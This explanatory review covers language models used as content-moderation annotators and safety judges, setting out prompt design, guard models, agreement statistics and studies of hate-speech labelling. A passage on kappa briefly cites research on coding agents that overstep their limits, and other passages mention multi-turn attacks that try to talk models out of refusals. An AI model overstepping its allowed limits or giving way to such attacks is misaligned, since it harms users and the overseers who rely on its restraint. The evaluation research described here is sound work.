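# Language models as judges and annotators of harmful content: reliability, bias and reproducibility

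## What are language models asked to do with harmful content, and why?

Content moderation means deciding whether a post, comment, image or video breaks a site's rules, and what to do if it does. People once did most of this by hand, but on large platforms classifiers (programs that learn to sort content from examples people have labelled) now check content first. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining human work as mostly edge cases, appeals and, increasingly, labelling training data. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the newest tool. Platforms are trialling them as moderators, researchers use them to label collections of posts, and AI developers use them to check how other language models respond to dangerous requests.

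These uses involve two jobs. A *model annotator* assigns labels, such as "hateful" or "not hateful", to texts, usually ones written by people. A *model judge* gives a verdict or score on another model's output, for instance on whether an answer is harmful. In both cases, researchers compare the model's judgements with *human reference labels*, which are people's judgements of the same items, and summarise the match with agreement scores. The human labels can also be wrong or conflict with one another.

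### From a comment to a label

Two sensible moderators could disagree about this invented comment under a local news story about bus lanes: "Pensioners shouldn't get a say in this. Half of them can't remember what day it is." The comment is rude about a group of people but contains no slur or threat.

To put the comment to a language model, someone has to write a prompt. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, build theirs by joining three pieces of text:

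*prompt = instruction + policy + content*

The instruction sets the task and the form of the answer. The policy is the written definition of harm. The content is the comment and any context the platform adds. In Meta's example prompt, this context includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The prompt then lists the policies as numbered steps and includes an instruction to give a final assessment. The answer must follow a fixed format, with one true-or-false or yes-or-no entry per step, so that a program can collect the results.

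Three things come back: a passage of reasoning, a label (violation or no violation) and a probability attached to that label. The probability needs explaining, since nobody has to ask the model to name a number. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text violates a policy, and Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, explain that its probability comes from the raw scores of those two words. If *a* is the score for "Yes" and *b* the score for "No", the usual conversion is

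P(Yes) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose "Yes" is half a point ahead for the bus-lane comment, so P(Yes) is about 0.62. In the last step, the system reports a violation if the probability is at or above a chosen cut-off. The same comment and model therefore produce a violation with a cut-off of 0.5 but not with one of 0.7. Liu and colleagues set their cut-off on a separate batch of labelled examples to reach a chosen balance between missed violations and false alarms. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, complain that researchers who relied on the Perspective API, Google's free toxicity-scoring service, often chose a cut-off arbitrarily and did not report it.

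Moderators call this approach "policy-as-prompt" when a general-purpose model receives the policy as an instruction. The policy may not be the model's only instruction. Neumann and colleagues point to the "prompt stack", in which the company that built the model places its own instructions above those of the platform using it.

### From an answer to a verdict

The second job is to judge the answers a model gives in a safety test. Testers send the model requests it should refuse and record its answers. For example, a tester might ask how to get into a neighbour's padlocked shed without the neighbour noticing. The model declines and suggests talking to the neighbour, but adds that cheap padlocks are easy to force at the shackle. The language model acting as judge has to assess whether that answer is harmful.

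The judge's input resembles the annotator's. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that receives an item, a safety definition and a context, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". The item can be the user's request alone or the request with the answer. The context can include task instructions, a few labelled examples, and background notes, such as an explanation of a slang term too recent to appear in the model's training data.

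Whether the shed response counts as harmful depends on the definition. The public test set Sorry-Bench counts an answer as unsafe when it complies with the request, so under its rule the judge could reasonably pass this one, because the model refused. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies their release) applies a stricter rule in its test of covert influence campaigns, where partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as harmful even if the response stops short of the full request. By that standard, the remark about the shackle is enough to make the response harmful. The system card also describes a real case of this kind, in which the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but went on to describe how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading, which the company calls deliberately conservative, flagged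 many such responses for their procedural detail, including ones that discouraged drug use, though a drug counsellor might call the same answer good practice.

AI developers use large language models (LLMs) to judge whether answers are unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that "LLM-based grading models" checked whether answers were unsafe under company policy, on requests whose topics included hateful content and illicit advice.

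### Kinds of judge

According to Alloula and colleagues, most safety judges are general-purpose models, such as GPT or Claude, with a safety definition in the prompt. The alternative is a *guard model*, which is trained specifically to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Guard models differ in what they return. Meta's Llama Guard 3 gives a safe-or-unsafe flag and a category from a list of 14 hazards. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, gives three yes-or-no outputs (whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal) but no category, so users can't see what type of harm it detected.

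An older type of safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without seeing the policy behind the labels, so it has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard model that instead takes the developer's written policy along with the content, and returns a conclusion and its reasoning. The developer can then change the rule by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model.

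A *closed model* runs only on its provider's servers, and the provider does not release the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download and store the weights of an *open-weight model*, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, and run the model on infrastructure they control.

A judge can rate an answer on a scale instead of giving a yes or no, which helps when answers are harmful to different degrees. In one set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attackers try over several turns to talk the model out of its refusals, and a response scores worse if it could meaningfully help someone carry out the harmful request. A judge can also compare two replies to the same request and pick the safer one, but this only ranks them, and the safer reply may still be harmful. Anthropic uses a related method to test political even-handedness. It gives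 the model being tested 1,350 pairs of prompts that present opposing political perspectives, and a Claude model scores, among other things, whether the two sides of a pair received answers of similar depth and quality.

### Three kinds of harm

"Harmful" covers at least three things, which the bus-lane comment helps to distinguish. *Toxicity* concerns how something is said. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built Perspective, defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". The remark about pensioners probably meets this definition.

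*Hate speech* attacks people for a protected characteristic, such as race or religion. Whether the comment is hate speech depends on whose list of characteristics applies. OpenAI's moderation service, as Chance and Chang quote it, names race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. Age is not on the list, so the comment doesn't qualify unless one reads the jibe about memory as a jibe about disability. It fits better in the service's separate category for harassment, which covers harassing language "towards any target". Rude language that doesn't target a protected group is toxic but not hateful. Hartmann and colleagues object that researchers often treat toxicity and hate speech as the same thing, and draw conclusions about hate speech from toxicity scores that were never built to support such conclusions.

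*Unsafe advice* is defined by its consequences rather than its tone, so polite instructions for hurting someone are unsafe, while an insulting reply with no useful content is not. The bus-lane comment offers no advice. Here too, what counts as unsafe depends on place and purpose. Alloula and colleagues give the example of a question about alcohol, which is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and unremarkable elsewhere, and note that violence is usually acceptable in fiction but tends to be restricted in a general chatbot. Age also matters. OpenAI has published ready-made prompts that set out policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as romantic roleplay and age-restricted goods.

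Even within one category, small differences in a definition's wording can decide a case. Some communities have reclaimed slurs once used against them and now use them affectionately among themselves. Llama Guard 3 defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". Chance and Chang argue that this definition, read faithfully, does not cover affectionate use. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy explicitly lists racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, so it is unclear how the policy applies to such use. A reported share of "hateful" posts therefore conveys very little without the definition used.

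### Why use a model?

The most obvious reason to use language models for moderation is the volume of content. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* that people upload billions of images and videos a day to platforms such as Facebook and X. Human moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift.

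Careful labels take far longer to produce. Liu and colleagues describe the process at Meta, where policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Training expert reviewers then takes a couple of months. The reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, and each round of correction adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost of labelling at least tenfold. Safety testing is also hard to automate, because a program can't check a response against a single correct answer as it can with a sum. Anthropic's standard set of harmful requests alone spans 16 policy areas in seven languages, and a person or an automated judge has to assess the responses again for each new model.

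*CoPE* (2025) argues that off-the-shelf language models are too slow and expensive for moderation at scale, and introduces a small specialised labelling model instead. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only selected content to its slower reasoning model. Even so, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

The remaining reason is the harm that moderating may do to moderators. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. More than three-quarters reported exposure to hate speech. On a ten-question measure of psychological distress, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and about a third reached a level associated with clinical depression. Moderators who encountered distressing content daily had higher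 distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to the suffering of others) than those who encountered it less often, though their general wellbeing was not significantly lower. A survey at one firm cannot prove that the content caused the distress, but the high response rate makes self-selection an unlikely explanation for the result.

Automation relieves only part of this burden. People still have to produce the reference labels, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes similar exposure among a newer group, red-teamers, who repeatedly provoke AI models into producing disturbing material and document the results.

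### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can label a harmful answer harmless or a harmless answer harmful, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose testers send a model 200 harmful requests (an invented number), and both people and a model judge label its answers.

| | Judge flags as harmful | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful by human reference labels | 30 | 10 | 40 |
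| Harmless by human reference labels | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that humans labelled harmful, here 30 of 50, or 60%. *Recall*, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that the judge flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless items that it does not flag, here 140 of 160, or 87.5%. Raising the cut-off generally raises specificity and lowers recall.

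Precision also depends on how common harmful content is. If the same judge, with the same recall and specificity, labels 16,000 forum posts of which 1% are harmful, it flags 120 of the 160 harmful posts and 1,980 of the 15,840 harmless ones. Fewer than 6% of its flags are correct.

Safety tests usually report a different figure, the *attack success rate*, which is the share of harmful requests for which the tested model is judged to have given a harmful answer. In the table, it is 25% (50 of 200) by the judge's count and 20% by the human labels. Developers often publish the reverse, the share of requests that the model handled safely, which Anthropic calls the harmless response rate and OpenAI calls the safe completion rate. OpenAI cautions that its policies and graders change over time, so scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with the latest ones.

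## How is a model's agreement with human raters measured?

To measure a judge's precision or recall, researchers need a set of items that people have also labelled. They get one by running a validation study, in which they draw a sample of the texts, have several people label it without seeing the model's labels, and report how well the two sets of labels match.

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful social media posts about US elections, language models labelled all of the roughly 98,000 posts, and people labelled a random sample of 1,000. The researchers recruited 34 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and collected five labels for each sampled post. The workers had the same instructions and category definitions as the models. They also saw the same text, except for emojis, which the labelling site couldn't show and which appear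 in fewer than 10% of the posts. When several people label each item, researchers usually take the majority label as the reference.

### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every post has the same chance of selection, so the sample has roughly the same mix of posts as the collection. But harmful posts are often rare. If 1% of posts are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten, too few to learn much about what the judge misses.

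Stratified sampling divides the collection into groups and draws from each. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), which concerns English grammar rather than harm, sampled each combination of decade and genre in proportion to its size, so the sample had the same mix as the whole collection. Researchers can also take extra items from the groups where they expect to find a rare label. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), on risks to chatbot users' mental health, used a targeted sample like this. One person checked 644 chatbot responses for various risk factors, producing 2,959 yes-or-no labels, and the model's labels matched 92.4% of them. The paper warns that this figure describes the model's performance on the targeted sample, not its accuracy in the population.

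Oversampling flagged posts can make a judge's recall look much higher than it is across the whole collection. In an invented example, a judge flags 500 of 10,000 posts. Researchers draw 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts, and human raters find 80 harmful posts in the first group and 4 in the second. Within the sample, the judge caught 80 of 84 harmful posts, a recall of 95%. But each unflagged post in the sample represents 95 posts in the collection, while each flagged one represents only five. With the sample weighted accordingly, the judge caught about 400 harmful posts and missed about 380, a recall of about 51%. Anyone who oversamples has to apply this weighting before reporting a figure for the whole collection.

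Weighting can't correct for a validation sample that differs in kind from the texts the judge will label, a mismatch called *distribution shift*. A judge that does well on English insults from one forum may do badly on another forum, in another language or on coded slurs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges on several public test sets. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where experts had picked the better of two chatbot answers, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Neither set is about harm, but a drop that large is a good reason not to rely on validation results from different material.

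### Labelling without the model's answers in view

Showing people the model's labels and asking them to correct mistakes, which is meant to save time, can raise the model's measured agreement with them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes to quotes from community conversations, most of them about COVID-19. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others saw none. The researchers scored GPT-4 against each group's majority labels using F1, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the workers who had seen no suggestions, while the same labels scored 0.79 against those who had seen its text suggestions. One theme, basing decisions on data, was assigned to 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, though those who saw them also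 had an extra question to answer.

*The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that expert annotators' average similarity to the model's labels rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. This influence is therefore not limited to crowdworkers on an ambiguous task, who may be unusually easy to sway. Labels that people made by reviewing a model's output are poor evidence of that model's accuracy.

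### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest score is the share of items on which the two sides match:

percentage agreement = items with matching labels / all items

Two raters who flag posts at random will still match on many of them, especially if both flag very few. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matches, and pₑ is the share expected by chance if each rater flagged the same number of posts without regard to their content. Kappa is 1 when the raters match on everything, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often than that.

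Suppose people flag 50 of 1,000 posts, the model flags 50, and 20 posts are on both lists. The people flagged 30 posts that the model passed, and the model flagged 30 that the people passed. They disagree on 60 posts and agree on 940, or 94%. By chance, both would flag a post with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, which add up to 0.905. So

κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

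Now suppose harm is common. Each side flags 500 posts, with 470 in common. They again disagree on 60, but the chance level is now 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and

κ = (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.88

| | Rare harm | Common harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 20 | 470 |
| Only people flag | 30 | 30 |
| Only the model flags | 30 | 30 |
| Neither flags | 920 | 470 |
| Percentage agreement | 94% | 94% |
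| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 40% | 94% |
| Recall | 40% | 94% |

Percentage agreement and kappa can differ partly because they were calculated on different items. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement. However, their percentage excludes items that people called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them. If both measures covered the same items and the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, so much of the gap probably comes from the ties.

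### Why rare harms pull kappa down

Kappa equals 1 minus the number of actual disagreements divided by the number expected by chance. If the model and the people disagree on 60 of 1,000 posts, kappa is 0.88 when harm is common and chance would produce 500 disagreements, but about 0.37 when harm is rare and chance would produce only 95. Most of the 94% agreement in the rare case comes from posts that neither side flagged. A program that never flagged anything would agree with the people on 95% of posts, one point more than the model, but its kappa would be 0.

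Kappa can be low when one label is rare, even if raters agree on most items, and some researchers treat this as a fault in the statistic. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), on coding agents that overstep their limits, reports a kappa of 0.85 between a model judge and people on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. It attributes the low scores largely to the rarity of those violations. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for the same reason and reports percentage agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently. The choice of statistic can greatly change the score. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated test questions, one set of human labels scores 0.25 on a version of kappa for several raters and 0.88 on AC1.

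For harmful content, the alternatives to kappa can hide how many harmful posts a judge misses. In the worked example, PABAK is 0.88 in both cases. AC1 is 0.93 when harm is rare and 0.88 when it is common, so the judge that misses 60% of the harmful posts gets a better score than the one that misses 6%. The low kappa in the rare case fairly reflects how badly the model does on harmful posts. But a kappa near zero could easily be an accident of the sample if it is based on only two or three harmful items.

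Precision and recall clearly distinguish the two cases, which is one reason to report them alongside kappa. They also show whether a judge tends to miss harmful posts or flag harmless ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, 50 of them harmful, suppose one judge flags 20 of the harmful posts and nothing else, while another flags all 50 along with 70 harmless posts. Both have a kappa of about 0.56. A platform that sends every flagged post to a human moderator could use the second judge, but the first would miss most of the harmful posts.

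### More raters, missing labels and scores

Cohen's kappa needs two raters who have both labelled every item. Large labelling projects rarely look like that, since workers come and go and each sees only some of the posts. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of raters, with missing labels and with ordered scales:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Dₒ is calculated by comparing the labels that different raters gave the same item, ignoring missing labels. Items with only one label are excluded because there is no second label to compare. Dₑ is calculated by pairing labels from the whole pool, regardless of which item they came from.

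Alpha can also account for how far apart two labels are. With plain categories, every mismatch counts equally. With numerical ratings, researchers usually square the difference, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers, 12 items and seven missing labels. Alpha is 0.743 when the labels are treated as plain categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as numbers with equal steps, because most of the mismatches are between neighbouring values. An alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers name the scale they used.

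For two raters who assign every item to a category, alpha and kappa are very close but not identical (0.369 and 0.368 in the rare-harm example), because alpha pools the two raters' labels to calculate chance agreement and adjusts for sample size. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes the two as equivalent in this case.

Alpha is just as sensitive to rare labels. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave model judges the same answers in six languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. When judging whether an answer was a refusal, one judge matched itself 99.89% of the time but had an alpha of 0.00, because almost none of the answers were refusals. Another matched itself every time and had no alpha value, presumably because it gave every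 answer the same label, which makes Dₑ zero. The researchers publish both figures for this reason. Their test measures whether a judge is consistent with itself, and a consistent judge can still disagree with people.

When people and models give scores instead of labels, many papers report a correlation. Unlike exact agreement, it measures whether the model gives higher scores to the answers that people rate as more harmful. But it doesn't detect a constant difference between their scores. If people rate four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 for harm and the model rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though none of the scores match. If a score of 4 or higher counts as harmful, people flag one answer and the model flags two.

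Rank correlations have the same limit because they compare only the order. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ranked 26 chatbots by how often a model judge found them encouraging unhealthy attachment or breaking related rules. Replacing the judge with either of two others barely changed the order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. This is good evidence for the ranking, but it doesn't establish that the judges found similar numbers of violations or that people would have found those violations too. The researchers checked their main judge against people separately.

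### What would a person score?

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that individual annotators also depart from the majority label, so a human wouldn't match it on 100% of posts either. A model that matches it on 90% of posts therefore isn't necessarily ten points below human performance.

Suppose five people label 1,000 posts. They are unanimous on 700, split four to one on 200 and split three to two on the other 100. The average person then matches the majority on 92% of posts, and the model's 90% is close to what one more rater might achieve. The 92% slightly overstates human agreement, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. A fairer method compares each person with the majority of the *other* raters, and does the same for the model.

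Two of these raters picked at random agree on only 86% of posts. The model's 90% is its agreement with the majority of five raters, which is more stable than any one rater's judgment, so the two figures don't show that the model is better than a human. Omar and colleagues turn a like-for-like comparison of models and humans into a formal test of whether a model can replace annotators. Studies with a single annotator, such as *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, have no human agreement rate to compare with the model's.

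Raters can also agree with each other and be wrong. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may mean that the texts are ambiguous or that people differ for good reasons over what is harmful.

### How high is high enough?

Papers often describe kappa in words, using a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and higher values "almost perfect". *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) studies chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. It describes two judges' agreement with the human raters' consensus as substantial (0.75 and 0.68) and a third's as moderate (0.56), but kappa on the separate criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

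The label given to a kappa value depends on the scale used. McHugh, in a 2012 guide to kappa for medical researchers, argued that Landis and Koch's scale calls very little agreement "substantial", and proposed stricter bands. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study that applied both scales, lists 0.60 to 0.79 as "moderate" and 0.40 to 0.59 as "weak" on McHugh's scale. All three judges of the psychosis replies would be rated one grade lower on McHugh's scale than on Landis and Koch's.

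McHugh's stricter bands rest on a doubtful argument, however. The guide equates a reliability of 0.50 to 0.60 with data that are 40% to 50% wrong, yet in the worked example a kappa of 0.37 corresponds to disagreement on 6% of the posts. No fixed scale can allow for how rare the harm is or how serious a mistake would be. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York teaching page, more sensibly says that good agreement depends on how the assessment is used.

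### What a hundred items can show

Any agreement score from a sample is an estimate, and small samples leave a lot of room for luck. A common approximation for kappa's standard error, which *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials* applies to infant hearing tests, is

SE = √[ pₒ(1 − pₒ) / ( n(1 − pₑ)² ) ]

where n is the number of items. The 95% confidence interval is kappa plus or minus 1.96 times this.

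If the rare-harm example had only 100 posts, the model and the raters would each flag five, with two in common. Kappa would still be 0.37, but its interval would run from about −0.12 to 0.86, or from worse than chance to "almost perfect". Missing one of the two shared posts would lower kappa to 0.19, and catching one more harmful post would raise it to 0.52. Recall would also be imprecise, since two out of five is compatible with a true recall between about 5% and 85%. With 1,000 posts, kappa's interval narrows to roughly 0.21 to 0.52. In the common-harm example, even 100 posts give an interval of 0.79 to 0.97.

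*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many items people should review. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* cites simulations in which labelling about 1% of a dataset was enough to validate a classifier, provided the human raters agreed well with each other. But the width of the confidence interval around an agreement score depends mainly on the number of items labelled, and 1% is 980 items in a dataset of 98,000 posts but only 100 in a dataset of 10,000. Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items often suffice for their replacement test. That test gives a yes-or-no decision, and using it doesn't make a kappa calculated from 100 items more precise.

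For a simple proportion there is a standard formula, which *IncompeBench* (2026), a test set for music search, uses to plan its human checks:

n = Z² p(1 − p) / e²

The number of items needed to estimate a proportion is n = Z²p(1 − p)/e², where Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected proportion and e is the margin of error. With p at 0.5, the most cautious choice, a margin of five percentage points requires 385 items. Estimating recall with the same margin requires 385 harmful items. If 5% of posts are harmful, a simple random sample would need about 7,700 posts to contain that many.

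## How well do models label hate speech and abuse written by people?

Claims that language models could replace paid annotators appeared within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The best known comes from *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). The study gave 6,183 tweets and news articles to ChatGPT and to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with the same written instructions. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, and its labels cost about a thirtieth as much.

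None of the tasks involved hate speech. The texts were mostly about content moderation or politics, and the annotators marked their relevance, topic, stance and framing. "Accuracy" meant agreement with trained research assistants, and only on texts where both assistants had chosen the same label. The assistants agreed with each other about 79% of the time, so the score leaves out the roughly one-fifth of texts they disagreed on. It also can't show that ChatGPT was better than the assistants, because it treats their labels as correct. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed with each other more often (91% or 97%, depending on a randomness setting) than two assistants did, but a second run tends to repeat the first run's mistakes.

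Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, tested ChatGPT on implicit hate speech, which conveys hostility without slurs or open insults. An invented example is "Funny how the bins started overflowing the month those families moved in." ChatGPT recognised 636 of 795 tweets as hateful, or 80%. But earlier annotators had labelled all 795 hateful, so the test measured only recall, and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Mechanical Turk workers then re-judged the 159 tweets that ChatGPT had not called hateful, and tended to agree with ChatGPT. Nobody re-judged the other 636, so any false alarms among them would have gone unnoticed.

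### Do the labels match people's?

Newer models still agree only moderately with people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions fixed but varied the set-up in 12 ways, for instance by presenting tweets singly or in batches of six. The median kappa was 0.91 between a model's repeated runs with the same set-up, 0.76 between set-ups, and 0.54 against the human majority label.

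*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) looked for hostility to immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. One model picked out 25,974 comments about immigration, and two others, the closed GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3.5, labelled them. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of the comments. The crowdworkers and both labelling models answered the same two questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes.

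The crowd confirmed 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 called hostile when the model was asked two questions, and 49% when it was asked a single overall question. With the single question, the model tended to flag any comment that combined immigration vocabulary with a negative tone. It flagged 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition, compared with 34% with two questions. The human rate was within a point of the two-question figure.

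By a rough calculation, GPT-5.2's "hostile" labels were about as dependable as a single crowdworker's. The model's precision was 61%. The crowdworkers often disagreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.43 and 0.49. If about 22% of labels are "hostile", an alpha of 0.45 means that two workers disagree on about 19% of comments, and that when one worker calls a comment hostile, a second agrees only about 57% of the time.

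On GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, the main problem is missed abuse. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) tested a model with 120 billion parameters on 898 conversations that people had already labelled. The model labelled all 696 harmless conversations correctly but found only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. Its agreement with the human labels was 89%, with a kappa of about 0.61, which counts as "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale even though it missed half the toxic conversations. Toxicity on GitHub is often condescending or dismissive, as in "Did you even read the documentation?", and may contain no abusive words for a model to detect.

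Rahman and colleagues used a smaller model to label 124,757 more conversations. For each one, it returned a label and eight scores for features such as escalation and subtle criticism. A separate program used these scores to find conversations where the label was probably wrong. Two researchers reviewed the 1,874 conversations it selected, 1.5% of the total, in about 16 hours. They changed 169 labels, 155 of them from harmless to toxic, and ended up with 946 toxic conversations. In tests on the original 898 conversations, the program found 69% of the small model's errors. Selecting conversations where the model's stated confidence was low found 14%, and selecting those where a second model disagreed found about 5%.

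The researchers also checked 5,000 conversations that the program had not selected, found 11 errors, and estimated that 99.9% of the labels were correct. That figure is a poor measure of recall when so few conversations are toxic. Four of the 4,800 conversations that the model had labelled harmless were toxic, which suggests about 100 missed cases in the whole collection (plausibly between roughly 30 and 260), compared with 946 found. The true number may be higher, because the reviewers could see the model's labels, and the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues found that people are more likely to choose a label when they see that a model has suggested it. *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) used a better method to label claims in hateful posts. When a person and a model disagreed, a second person saw both labels in random order, without knowing which was the model's.

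Most of this evidence concerns English or German. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models, none newer than early 2025, on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Three graduate students had voted on which of six labels fitted each comment. F1 scores around 0.4 were common. GPT-4o Mini, for example, scored 0.42 on comments about politicians. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

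It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the language, because the study has no English comparison and its labels overlap. One commenter demanded that a man "be beaten with shoes" and thrown out of the national cricket board. The students labelled the comment "violence", but "offensive" would also be reasonable. The models did better when the researchers reduced the number of labels, and removing "offensive" helped most. No model reached the kappa of 0.85 that the paper required for a "human-like" rating, but the average pair of crowdworkers in the TikTok study reached only 0.47.

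### Does a classifier trained on the labels work as well?

Researchers and platforms often want labels only as training data for a small classifier that can process millions of posts cheaply. The classifier's performance then matters more than the labels themselves. Hakimi and colleagues trained four small language models on human or model labels and scored the resulting classifiers against the crowd's majority labels on separate comments. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and non-hostile comments.

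| Small model | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | Full pool, GPT-5.2 | Full pool, Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.748 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.724 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.730 |

Three of the four small models performed as well when trained on 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels as on 3,800 human labels, and the fourth performed better with the GPT-5.2 labels. This fits the earlier calculation, because each human training label came from a single worker. Training on all 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels gave better results than the human labels for three of the four models. The full GPT-5.2 set cost $28, compared with $316 for the 3,800 human labels. Qwen3.5's labels did about as well as the human ones overall.

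A classifier can learn well from imperfect labels if the errors are scattered, because they form no pattern, but it will learn a consistent error. GPT-5.2 labeled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and every other model version the researchers tried also flagged far too many. So few comments are about this topic that these errors have almost no effect on the overall score. A researcher studying debates about borders could therefore choose the highest-scoring classifier in the table and still get badly wrong results.

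Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of the errors made by classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. Many platforms send only uncertain cases to human moderators, who would catch fewer of these mistakes.

### Hard cases and disagreement between providers

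Some posts are hard to label because their meaning depends on something outside the text. "Here they come again" could be friendly under a video of a football team and hostile under one of asylum seekers. The TikTok comments all responded to videos that neither the people nor the models saw.

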